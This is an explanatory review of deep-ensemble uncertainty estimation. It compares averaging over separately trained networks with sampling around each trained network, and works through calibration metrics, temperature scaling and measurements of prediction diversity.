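# Within-Mode Sampling and Between-Mode Diversity in Deep Ensemble Uncertainty Estimates

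## Background: modes, ensembles and calibrated predictions

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same design and training data, each trained separately from its own random starting point. Its prediction is the average of the networks' output probabilities, and disagreement among the networks serves as a measure of uncertainty. Each network ends its training at one good solution, or mode. Many slightly different networks near that mode also fit the data well, so the ensemble can also average predictions from several networks around each mode. With a limit of twenty network evaluations per prediction, a user could run twenty separately trained networks once each, or sample five variants around each of four. The question is whether more modes or more samples per mode would give more trustworthy probabilities.

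The two options also differ in how much computation they need before prediction. Twenty separate networks take twenty training runs, while four networks with five variants each take four runs plus the computation for sampling. Given the success of deep ensembles, which average between modes, Holodnak and Wollaber (2021) ask in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging for Neural Networks* whether averaging within modes helps as well.

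### Weights, loss, posterior and mode

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and θ denotes one complete setting of them. For an input x, such as a photograph, a classification network with weights θ outputs a probability p(y | x, θ) for each possible label y.

Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data D. The usual loss is the negative log likelihood, to which each training example contributes minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. A probability of 1 adds nothing, 0.5 adds 0.69 and 0.01 adds 4.6.

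The loss can be viewed as a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss there. Training moves the weights downhill until they settle in a valley. The landscape has a great many valleys, and the random starting weights and the random order of the training examples determine which one a run reaches. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) illustrates this on a toy landscape with two weights. Four sets of weights saved late in one run all lie in the same valley, while four independent runs end in several different valleys.

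Bayesian statistics turns the landscape upside down. It starts from a prior p(θ), which states how plausible each weight setting is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each setting in light of the data:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator requires an integral over every possible weight setting, which nobody can compute for a large network. Training gets by without it, because p(D) does not depend on θ. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign gives

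−log p(θ | D) = −Σ_n log p(y_n | x_n, θ) − log p(θ) + constant

The sum over n is the ordinary loss. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with variance σ², then −log p(θ) is ‖θ‖²/2σ² plus a constant, which is the penalty on large weights that practitioners often add to reduce overfitting. McAfee and Barnes (2025), who train ensembles to forecast El Niño in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, point out that lowering the penalised loss raises the posterior, so each trained network sits at a local peak of the posterior. A mode is the region of weight space around one such peak.

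### Averaging over weights

Ordinary training keeps one peak and discards the rest of the posterior. The alternative is Bayesian model averaging, which uses every weight setting in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, point out that a single trained network is a crude approximation of this integral, with all the probability on one setting of the weights. This does little harm when the data leave little uncertainty about the weights. For modern networks, though, the data usually leave many settings possible, and settings that fit the training data equally well can disagree about a new input. A single network doesn't reveal this disagreement, and its predictions tend to be overconfident.

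Since the integral is out of reach too, the practical version draws J weight settings from an approximate posterior q(θ) and averages their outputs:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/J) Σ_j p(y | x, θ_j)

Each term requires one network evaluation, so the choice of draws matters. Wilson and Izmailov argue that the aim is an accurate average prediction, and that approximating the posterior faithfully is only a means to it. If two weight settings both fit the data but compute nearly the same function, the second adds almost nothing to the average. They expect this redundancy much more often among draws from the same mode than among draws from different modes.

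Their small synthetic test supports this. They ran 200 long Markov chains to closely approximate the exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to this reference than a standard method confined to one mode, which was badly overconfident between clusters of data. More samples kept improving the ensemble but hardly changed the one-mode method's results. The one-mode method was a rather simple approximation, though, so the test is better evidence about staying in one mode than about adding good local samples to many modes.

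Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, write all the options as one mixture over K modes:

q(θ) = Σ_k π_k q_k(θ)

Here q_k is a distribution over weights near the k-th trained network, and π_k is that network's share of the total. The shares add up to 1. In a deep ensemble each q_k is a single point, the trained network itself, and each share is 1/K. Within-mode sampling gives each q_k some width, so that a draw lands near the trained network instead of exactly on it. With S draws from each of K modes, the prediction is

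(1/KS) Σ_k Σ_s p(y | x, θ_ks)

and costs K × S evaluations. Shrink the widths to zero and the deep ensemble comes back. So the dispute over local sampling can be put as a question about one quantity: for a given number of modes, is the best width greater than zero? The shares matter less. When Jordahn and colleagues fitted them to held-out data for image classifiers, they came out almost exactly equal.

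### The original proposal

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, offered deep ensembles as a substitute for Bayesian neural networks, which were harder to implement and slower to train. They trained several networks, five by default, on the full training set with different random starts and different shufflings of the data, and then averaged the output probabilities. An optional step, adversarial training, added slightly perturbed inputs. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, the classical way to make ensemble members differ, gave worse results in their experiments. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the random starts and shuffling already supplied enough variety.

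On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, one network had an error rate of 22.2% and an average negative log likelihood of 0.959. An ensemble of five networks reduced these to 19.1% and 0.809, and an ensemble of ten to 18.7% and 0.789. The first four extra networks therefore lowered the negative log likelihood by 0.150, and the next five by only 0.020. These diminishing returns are a large part of the appeal of within-mode sampling, since drawing more samples from the modes already found might still improve predictions when adding another mode helps so little.

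Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one weight setting is correct and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines models and can do better when none of them is right. Wilson and Izmailov replied that the members are retrainings of one architecture, so with enough data they would settle on a single hypothesis, just as a Bayesian average does. Some of this disagreement is about terminology. McAfee and Barnes add the more substantive point that every member sits at a peak, so adding members never turns the ensemble into the true posterior. Within-mode sampling is meant to cover the slopes around each peak, which the ensemble misses however many peaks it includes.

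### Two kinds of uncertainty

A forecast of 50% can arise in two ways, which *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with the example of consulting several doctors. If every doctor finds the case too unclear to call, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the outcome itself and more data of the same kind will not remove it. The uncertainty is epistemic if half the doctors are sure of one diagnosis and half are sure of another. It then concerns which model is right, and more data could reduce it.

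The usual way to separate the two relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is zero for a certain prediction and 0.693 for an even split between two classes. The decomposition is

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement

with the left side standing for total uncertainty, the average entropy for the aleatoric part and the disagreement for the epistemic part. Suppose ten networks all output (0.5, 0.5). The total is 0.693 and all of it is aleatoric. Now suppose five output (1, 0) and five output (0, 1). The averaged forecast is still (0.5, 0.5) and the total is still 0.693, but each network on its own is certain, so the whole amount is epistemic.

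A deep ensemble captures only part of the epistemic uncertainty, since its members all share one dataset. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) split the total into variation from the sampling of the data and variation from randomness in training. Ensemble disagreement corresponds to the variation from training, which was the larger share in their experiments. They offer this as an explanation of why ensembles work as well as they do.

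The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the formula suggests. With finite data, the two terms only estimate how much uncertainty further data would leave (aleatoric) or remove (epistemic), and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that these estimates can be far off. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites evidence that aleatoric measures detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic measures do, although only epistemic uncertainty is supposed to indicate unfamiliarity.

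Disagreement can still be a useful warning sign. McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles of 100 networks on simulated climate data and applied them to a simulated warmer future. Disagreement among the networks reliably indicated growing forecast error, while the aleatoric estimate became less reliable. It seems safest to treat the split as a diagnostic that often works and to judge methods by scoring their predictions against outcomes.

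### Calibration and how to score it

Predictions are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Confidence means the probability the network assigns to its top-ranked class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the networks of their day were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much worse calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident.

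Their main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If a model makes 100 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 80 right, and makes another 100 at 0.6 and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

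The Brier score and the log score are computed separately for each prediction. Suppose a network outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first class is correct.

- **Brier score:** the squared distance from the outcome (1, 0, 0), which is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. Lower is better, and the worst possible value is 2. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also divide by the number of classes, which would turn 0.14 into 0.047, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.
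- **Log score:** the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, ln 0.7 = −0.357. Higher is better. Its average over a test set is the log predictive density, which papers abbreviate as LPPD or ELPD. Many report it with the sign flipped, as negative log likelihood.

If the third class had been the true one, the Brier score would have been 1.34 and the log score −2.303. The log score has no lower bound, so a single confident mistake can dominate an average.

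Both are proper scores, so stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score. In a two-class problem, the overconfident group in the ECE example, with 80 of 100 predictions right at 0.9 confidence, averages a log score of −0.545. At 0.8 confidence, the same predictions would average −0.500.

ECE lacks this property, and a useless predictor can get a perfect value. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the standard case: if 60% of examples belong to one class, a classifier that outputs 60% for every input has an ECE of zero. A classifier that outputs 90% for half of the inputs and 30% for the other half also has an ECE of zero if both outputs match the observed frequencies. But it is accurate 80% of the time instead of 60%, and its average log score is higher (−0.468 against −0.673).

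The difference between those log scores is what *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) calls refinement, which is how much of the variation in outcomes the predictions capture. A proper score adds refinement and calibration together, while ECE is meant to measure only calibration. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) notes that ensembling can improve an overall proper score while creating or amplifying miscalibration, so a rise in ECE after averaging does not by itself mean that the predictions got worse.

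ECE also has technical faults. Bins with few predictions give noisy estimates of the gap between confidence and accuracy, and a tiny change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin and change the ECE abruptly. It is still widely used, and Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, wonders whether it is simply easy and intuitive enough to stay. Reporting ECE next to a proper score does little harm, but ECE alone cannot show whether one method predicts better than another.

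### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects much miscalibration with little computation. A classification network first computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number T before this conversion. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. At T = 2, for example, the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

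The standard way to choose T, described in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), is to minimise the negative log likelihood on labelled data held back from training. The problem is convex and quick to solve. The method fails mainly when the held-back set is so small that the network makes no mistakes on it. The best-fitting T then shrinks towards zero, which makes the predictions more overconfident.

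For the 200 predictions in the ECE example, again treated as two-class, the best T is about 1.54. It lowers the confidences from 0.9 to 0.81 and from 0.6 to 0.57, and the ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The group that was already calibrated gets slightly worse because the same T applies to both groups. The gain can be much larger on real networks. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 16.53% to 1.26%.

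The correction can be applied to an ensemble's averaged prediction or to each member before averaging. Heiss and colleagues stress that deep ensembles need correcting because their construction doesn't guarantee calibration. They also object that scaling the averaged prediction moves aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the same direction. Their method fits two numbers, a temperature for the members' outputs and a factor that increases or decreases the members' disagreement. On text classification, five networks with this correction could beat temperature-scaled ensembles of up to fifty networks on log likelihood.

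If within-mode sampling only softens overconfident outputs, rescaling them with one or two fitted parameters may do the same job with almost no computation. To justify its extra computation, sampling would have to improve something that rescaling leaves largely unchanged, such as how inputs are ranked by confidence. Systems that abstain when confidence is low depend on that ranking, and Rabanser finds that calibration alone cannot correct errors in it.

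### The methods compared

The sampling methods differ in how they set the width of each q_k. Last-layer sampling varies only the output layer, often using a Laplace approximation, which is a Gaussian whose spread comes from the curvature of the loss at the trained solution. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights reached late in a training run. A Bayesian deep ensemble starts a Markov chain from every member, and each chain is a random walk that visits weights of high posterior probability more often. A snapshot ensemble instead collects its members from a single training run.

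Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 samples from each SWAG Gaussian, so an ensemble of ten members needed 200 evaluations per prediction. Jordahn and colleagues used 200 evaluations in total, divided evenly among up to 20 members. Both studies compared methods with equal numbers of trained networks, so the sampling methods used at least ten times as many evaluations as the plain ensemble. A tie therefore favors the plain ensemble if evaluations are the limiting resource, but not if training runs are.

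In the table, K is the number of members or snapshots and S the number of samples per member.

| Method | What it samples | Training runs | Evaluations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | One point at one mode | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | One point at each of K modes | K | K |
| Snapshot ensemble | The weights at the end of each of K learning-rate cycles | 1, long enough for K cycles | K |
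| Last-layer sampling in an ensemble | S settings of the output layer at each member | K, plus a fit for each output layer | K for the earlier layers, K × S for the output layer |
| SWAG around every member | S draws from a Gaussian around each member | K, sometimes with extra passes through the data | K × S |
| Bayesian deep ensemble | S points along a Markov chain from each member | K, plus K chains | K × S |

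## Theory: what averaging within and between modes can gain

Each trained network's predictions depend partly on its random initialization, and averaging over networks reduces this dependence. The size of the reduction depends on the number of modes K, the number of samples per mode S, and how much predictions vary within and between modes.

### Splitting the variance

Take one input and the probability that a network gives to the true class. Suppose each training run ends at a randomly chosen mode, and write the output of sample s at mode k as

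p_ks = μ + b_k + w_ks

Here μ is the average over all the modes that training can reach, b_k is the distance of mode k's own average from μ, and w_ks is the further deviation of one sample from its mode's average. Let b_k have variance σ_b² and w_ks variance σ_w², with all deviations independent and zero on average. An average over K modes with S samples each contains KS independent values of w but only K independent values of b, because all the samples from one mode share the same b_k. The variance of the average is therefore

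σ_b²/K + σ_w²/(KS)

Drawing more samples per mode shrinks only the second term. For example, if predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2 between modes and 0.03 within a mode, then σ_b² = 0.04 and σ_w² = 0.0009.

| Modes K | Samples per mode S | Evaluations | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.00818 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.00801 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.00409 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.01005 |
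| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.00205 |

Going from one sample per mode to twenty at K = 5 takes twenty times as many evaluations and cuts the variance by about 2%. Infinitely many samples would cut it by 2.2%, whereas doubling K halves the variance. With twenty evaluations in total, using twenty modes with one sample each gives about a fifth of the variance of using four modes with five samples each.

For a fixed number of evaluations KS, the second term is also fixed, so variance is lowest with as many modes as possible. Within-mode sampling can do better only if training runs are the scarce resource. Suppose one training run takes c times as much compute as one extra sample. For a given total compute, variance is then lowest at S = √(c σ_w²/σ_b²). With c = 1,000 and the variances above, that is about five samples per mode, which improves on one sample per mode by only 1.4% for the same total compute.

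The gain depends on the ratio of the two variances. If σ_w² were 0.02, twenty samples at K = 5 would cut the variance by 32%, a worthwhile reduction.

The calculation also leaves out bias. The expected squared error includes the squared gap between μ and the right answer, which increasing K or S doesn't reduce. A deep ensemble also uses the trained network at the peak of each mode rather than a random draw from the mode, and that network's output may differ from the average output of the samples around it. Where they differ, sampling shifts the prediction systematically, and this shift could matter more than the small reduction in variance.

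### The averaging gain

The log score has an exact identity of its own, which needs no assumption about independence. Write KL(p ‖ q) for the extra log loss, on average, from predicting q when outcomes actually follow p. For K predictions q_1 to q_K with average q̄,

(1/K) Σ_k KL(p ‖ q_k) = KL(p ‖ q̄) + Δ

Δ = E_p[log q̄(y) − (1/K) Σ_k log q_k(y)]

In the proof, the log p(y) terms cancel for each outcome y, which leaves the log of the average minus the average of the logs. Because the logarithm is concave, this difference is never negative, and it is zero only if all the predictions agree. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) calls Δ the averaging gain and applies the identity to networks pretrained on synthetic datasets, which then make predictions for a new dataset in a single pass.

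Suppose two ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true class. Their average of 0.7 has a log loss of 0.357, while the members' own losses average 0.399, so averaging reduces the loss by 0.043. Now suppose two samples from one mode assign probabilities of 0.93 and 0.87. Their average of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.1054, while the samples' own losses average 0.1059. The reduction is 0.0006, about 77 times smaller.

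These pairs have the same variances as in the previous example, 0.04 and 0.0009. For small disagreements, the gain is roughly the variance divided by twice the squared mean, so the same amount of disagreement produces a much larger gain when the true class received a low probability. Two samples that give the true class 0.10 and 0.04 are also only 0.03 from their mean, but averaging them gains 0.10. If within-mode sampling has a large effect on the log score anywhere, it is probably on confident mistakes.

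When several modes each have several samples, the total gain is the gain from averaging the modes' averages plus the mean gain from averaging within each mode. If one mode's samples give 0.93 and 0.87 and another's give 0.53 and 0.47, the gain between modes is again 0.043 and the mean gain within modes is 0.0012, so averaging within modes contributes about 3% of the total.

McAfee and Barnes point out that an ensemble's improvement over its average member on the Brier score equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes. In a two-class problem, this gain is 0.08 for members with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and 0.0018 for 0.93 and 0.87. It is also 0.0018 for 0.10 and 0.04, because the gain doesn't depend on which class is true. A method that mainly softens confident mistakes can therefore look much better on the log score than on the Brier score.

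The guaranteed gain is relative to the average performance of the models being averaged. No theorem guarantees that averaging samples around a trained network beats the network itself, and sampled weights usually fit the training data a little worse than that network does. If the network gave the true class a probability of 0.91 and two samples gave it 0.93 and 0.87, averaging the samples would give 0.90, which is slightly worse than the network alone despite the positive gain.

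Averaging also does not reduce an error that all the members share. If the true probability is 0.6 and every member outputs 0.9, the gain is zero and the ensemble keeps the full excess log loss of 0.31. Hülskamp and colleagues use the identity to split the members' average error into a shared part and a removable part. The removable part is associated with disagreement, which can be computed without labels, but measuring the shared part requires a reference answer. Close agreement among samples from one mode is therefore weak evidence that their prediction is right. Agreement among separately trained members is somewhat better evidence, though they still share an architecture and a dataset.

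A larger single network might match the improvement from an ensemble. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) describes work by Taiga Abe and colleagues, who found that a single larger model as accurate as an ensemble also gives equally good uncertainty estimates. On that account, ensembles have better uncertainty estimates because they are more accurate, and disagreement among members has no special value of its own. This doesn't contradict the identity, which compares an ensemble only with its own members.

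### Flattened confidence

The systematic shift from sampling is predictably towards lower confidence. In a two-class problem, only the difference a between the two logits matters, and the network outputs sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). This curve flattens as a grows above 0, so a rise in a adds less probability than an equal fall takes away. For example, the output at a = 3 is 0.953. Two samples with a = 1 and a = 5 also have an average a of 3, but their outputs are 0.731 and 0.993, which average only 0.862.

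If a has a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v, a standard formula called the probit approximation gives

average probability ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

The approximation replaces the sigmoid with a rescaled cumulative normal curve, whose average over a Gaussian has an exact expression. For a Gaussian logit with mean m = 3 and variance v = 4, it divides the mean by 1.60, which lowers the probability from 0.953 to about 0.867.

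Temperature scaling at T = 1.60 also divides the logit by 1.60. If v were the same for every input, within-mode sampling would just apply a temperature, but take more computation than temperature scaling. It would also be less flexible, because sampling around an unchanged mean logit can only lower confidence, whereas a fitted temperature can also raise it by being below 1.

Sampling can do better than temperature scaling if the variance is higher for inputs whose predictions are less reliable. Consider two inputs with m = 3, one with v = 0.5 and the other with v = 12. The first might resemble many training examples and the second only a few. Sampling gives them probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.78. Temperature scaling must give both the same probability because their logits are the same. Suppose 0.94 and 0.78 are the true frequencies and the two kinds of input are equally common. The sampled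 predictions then have an average log loss of 0.377, while the best single temperature gives 0.86 for both inputs and a loss of 0.405. Both sets of predictions are perfectly calibrated, so the whole improvement is in refinement.

That example makes within-mode sampling look more useful than it would be in a deep ensemble, because it starts from a single network. Members of an ensemble also disagree about the logit, and that disagreement already varies from input to input. Suppose the variance between modes is 4 and sampling adds 0.5. In a large ensemble, this lowers the probability from 0.867 to about 0.859. In a single network, the same 0.5 would lower it from 0.953 to 0.94. Good results for sampling around one network may therefore overstate what it adds to an ensemble. The extra variance is most useful on inputs where the members agree but are wrong.

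Sampling does have one practical advantage over a fitted temperature, which is that it needs no labelled held-back data.

### Calibrated members, underconfident ensembles

Flattening helps when the networks are overconfident. If they are already well calibrated, averaging them tends to make the prediction underconfident, as *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows. Suppose one member outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and another outputs (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Their top probabilities average 0.70, but the averaged prediction is (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), with a top probability of only 0.55. The top averaged probability can never exceed the average top probability, because each member gives the ensemble's chosen class at most the probability it gives its own top class.

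Suppose each member's average confidence over a test set equals its accuracy. The ensemble's average confidence is then at most the members' average accuracy. If the ensemble is more accurate than its average member, as it usually is, its average confidence is lower than its accuracy. Wu and Gales state the equivalent result that if the members and the ensemble all have average confidence equal to accuracy, the ensemble can't be more accurate than the members are on average.

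The proof uses a weak notion of calibration that takes only one average over the whole test set. Calibration at every confidence level is more complicated because members assign a given level to different inputs, and Wu and Gales say there is still no final theoretical answer. The effect is also specific to the top class. If every member's average probability for each class matches that class's frequency, the ensemble's average does too, regardless of accuracy.

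Their experiments show both sides of the effect. They trained four kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-100 and combined ten networks of each kind. One kind, LeNet, is a small design from 1998, and the other three are modern deep networks.

| Network | Accuracy, one network → ensemble | ECE, one network → ensemble | Negative log likelihood, one network → ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.12% → 49.20% | 2.86% → 11.55% | 2.27 → 1.97 |
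| DenseNet-100 | 76.00% → 81.32% | 11.72% → 2.54% | 1.06 → 0.67 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.87% → 82.69% | 9.41% → 1.58% | 0.90 → 0.63 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 80.06% → 83.45% | 4.76% → 3.22% | 0.80 → 0.62 |

The DenseNets were overconfident, so averaging corrected much of their miscalibration. LeNet was already close to calibrated, and averaging quadrupled its ECE. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore have favored the single LeNet, even though the ensemble was seven percentage points more accurate and had a better log likelihood.

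Fitting a temperature to the ensemble's averaged output reduced LeNet's ECE to 2.19%, whereas fitting one to each member before averaging left it at 3.24%. Wu and Gales therefore recommend calibrating the final prediction instead of the members. They chose temperatures to minimise ECE, which for DenseNet-100 lowered the ECE from 2.54% to 1.83% but raised the negative log likelihood from 0.670 to 0.685.

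Within-mode sampling flattens the ensemble's predictions further. If the members are overconfident, this can lower ECE for the same reason that raising the temperature would. If the members are calibrated, it can make an underconfident ensemble even less confident, even when the extra samples carry useful information. A fair comparison therefore requires fitting a temperature to each method's final output and then comparing proper scores. Comparing the raw outputs partly measures how overconfident the networks were to begin with.

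### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

The calculations so far treat averaging as a way to improve predictions and don't address whether the result matches the Bayesian model average. Within-mode samples are a refinement if a deep ensemble already approximates that average, but they might correct some of the error if it doesn't.

Wilson and Izmailov take the first position. In Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues' summary of the argument, the usual priors and likelihoods concentrate the posterior around the weight settings that fit the data best. Training finds such settings, so the trained networks can stand in for posterior samples. On this view, within-mode samples only refine the estimate. Wilson and Izmailov also expect redundancy among samples from the same mode, which limits how much these samples add.

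Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues find the intuition sensible and cite later evidence that ensemble predictions can come close to the exact average, but they stress that the connection is only approximate. In Wilson and Izmailov's own synthetic test, the ensemble members were at the peaks of a different posterior from the one the reference chains sampled. The chains used a prior variance of 0.1, while the members used 100 because smaller values led training to degenerate solutions.

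D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, object that ordinary ensembles have no guarantee of reaching the posterior. Nothing except random starts, noisy gradients and the number of peaks even keeps two members from ending at the same peak. Their remedy changes the update for each member i to

w_i ← w_i + ε [∇ log p(w_i | D) − Σ_j ∇k(w_i, w_j) / Σ_j k(w_i, w_j)]

The kernel k measures how close two members' weights are, and ε is the step size. The first term in the brackets is ordinary training, and the second pushes a member away from its neighbours. With infinitely many members, this push is exactly strong enough to make their distribution match the posterior.

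Networks with different weights can compute the same function, so D'Angelo and Fortuin also built ensembles that repel the members' outputs. On a one-dimensional regression problem, these ensembles showed proper uncertainty between two clusters of data, but plain ensembles and ensembles with repelled weights did not. Their finding is hard to reconcile with Wilson and Izmailov's more favourable result on a similar problem.

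The differences were small on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, the plain ensemble had a negative log likelihood of 0.277 and an ECE of 0.049. Ensembles with repelled weights had a negative log likelihood of 0.275–0.276 and an ECE of 0.049–0.053. Repelling outputs lowered the ECE to 0.044–0.047 but worsened the negative log likelihood to 0.282–0.288. The guarantee for infinitely many members evidently brings little benefit to an ensemble with only a few.

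Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, work out what ordinary ensembles converge to instead. They follow training in the limit of infinitely small steps, with no gradient noise, on a loss with countably many minima m_i. The distribution of trained networks then approaches

Σ_i Q_0(Θ_i) δ(m_i)

where Θ_i is the set of starting points from which training rolls down to m_i, Q_0(Θ_i) is the probability that a random start lies in that set, and δ(m_i) puts all the weight on the single point m_i. A mode's share thus depends on how many starting points lead to it, and its posterior probability plays no part. In real networks the minima usually form continuous sets, but Wild and colleagues argue that the dependence on the starting distribution remains.

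Suppose, for example, that mode A attracts 70% of random starts but holds only 20% of the posterior probability, and mode B has the rest of both. If A predicts 0.9 and B predicts 0.5, an infinitely large ensemble outputs 0.78, while the posterior average is 0.58. Adding members doesn't close this gap. Within-mode sampling doesn't close it either if each member contributes the same number of samples and the samples stay near their starting points. It replaces each point with a local spread, but the modes are still weighted 70% and 30%.

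Wild and colleagues add random noise to every training step, which turns each member's path into a Markov chain that in theory samples the posterior if it runs long enough. They compared plain ensembles, noisy ensembles, and noisy ensembles with repulsion on eight small regression datasets. The plain ensemble had the lowest negative log likelihood on three, the noisy one on three, and the repulsive one on two. To explain these results, they built a toy loss with 2,000 minima and trained 20 members with each method. Sixteen of the 20 ended up alone in their minima, and the members settled in the same minima under all three methods. The noise only moved them around within those minima.

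This is good evidence that a noisy point at each mode is no better than the peak, but it doesn't settle whether within-mode averaging helps. The noisy ensembles in that experiment kept only the last point of each path (S = 1), whereas a Bayesian deep ensemble averages many points along each path.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion by using the data to choose the prior, a procedure called empirical Bayes. They pick the prior π that maximises the average probability of the observed data, E_π[p(D | θ)]. An average can't exceed the largest value it includes, so the best prior puts all its weight on parameter settings that maximise the likelihood. The likelihood is the same at all of these settings, so by Bayes' rule the posterior equals the prior. A deep ensemble whose members all reach the maximum is such a distribution, and averaging its predictions is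 exact Bayesian averaging under that prior. Wild and colleagues keep the prior fixed, so the two results are compatible.

The mathematics is right, but it can't explain why ten different networks predict better than one, because a single network at the maximum satisfies the same conditions, and so do ten copies of it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion doesn't determine which of the infinitely many optimal priors to use, and that priors which the data cannot change may be too strong. They suggest two changes, neither of which they tested. The first is to choose a more diverse optimal prior, which might help and would favour more varied modes. The second is to use a prior with most of its weight near the best settings instead of exactly on them, which would favour within-mode sampling.

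The recent case for sampling depends less on whether the ensemble is Bayesian. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, agree that deep ensembles are a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases, and say that they lack local uncertainty and a principled way to weight their members. They would start a Markov chain from each ensemble member and judge the result by its predictions. They also concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks and that the chains explore only locally. Their method therefore keeps the ensemble's modes and, unless someone reweights the samples, the weight the ensemble gives each mode. Keeping those weights may do little harm to predictions, since the weights that Jordahn and colleagues fitted were almost equal. But the only part of the posterior that sampling can then add is the spread within each mode.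 The value of that spread depends on how much the outputs of real networks vary within a mode. Network size may also affect the comparison with between-mode averaging. D'Angelo and Fortuin cite a result that an ensemble's test error approaches that of a single network as the number of parameters goes to infinity. If separately trained networks become more alike as they grow, between-mode averaging has less to gain, and within-mode sampling would look better by comparison even if its own benefit stayed the same.

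## Measurements of trained networks: separate modes and snapshots

Researchers measure how much predictions vary within and between modes by training networks and comparing their outputs on the same images. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, did this with three networks on CIFAR-10, from a small one with 64% test accuracy to a ResNet with 90%. They repeated some of the experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

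### Disagreement between and within training runs

They compared weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two weight vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They compared predictions by the fraction of test images that two networks labeled differently. Networks saved at different points of one training run were similar on both measures. Networks from different random starts had nearly perpendicular weights and disagreed on many more labels. The perpendicular weights are weak evidence on their own, since almost any two random vectors with a million entries are nearly perpendicular.

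Fort and colleagues then sampled around each trained network in four ways. They moved the weights in random directions, switched off random units (dropout), and drew new weights from two Gaussians fitted to weights from late in training. The diagonal Gaussian gives each weight its own independent spread, and the low-rank Gaussian also captures the main directions in which the weights vary together.

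A sampler can always create disagreement by damaging the network, so disagreement has to be read together with accuracy. If a sample is just the original network with some labels flipped at random, its disagreement with the original is

(C − 1)(a* − a) / (Ca* − 1)

for C classes, original accuracy a* and sample accuracy a. With ten classes, an original at 90% and a sample at 85%, that is 5.6% of images. If the two networks' errors were unrelated, it would be 23.3%. Independently trained networks combined accuracy and disagreement better than all four kinds of sample, though they stayed below the limit for unrelated errors. The advantage grew with harder datasets and more powerful networks.

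The most useful measurements come from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. Fort and colleagues took five networks from each source and measured how far their predictions diverged from the group's average prediction. This divergence is the disagreement term in the entropy decomposition, up to a scale factor.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
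|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Points along one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

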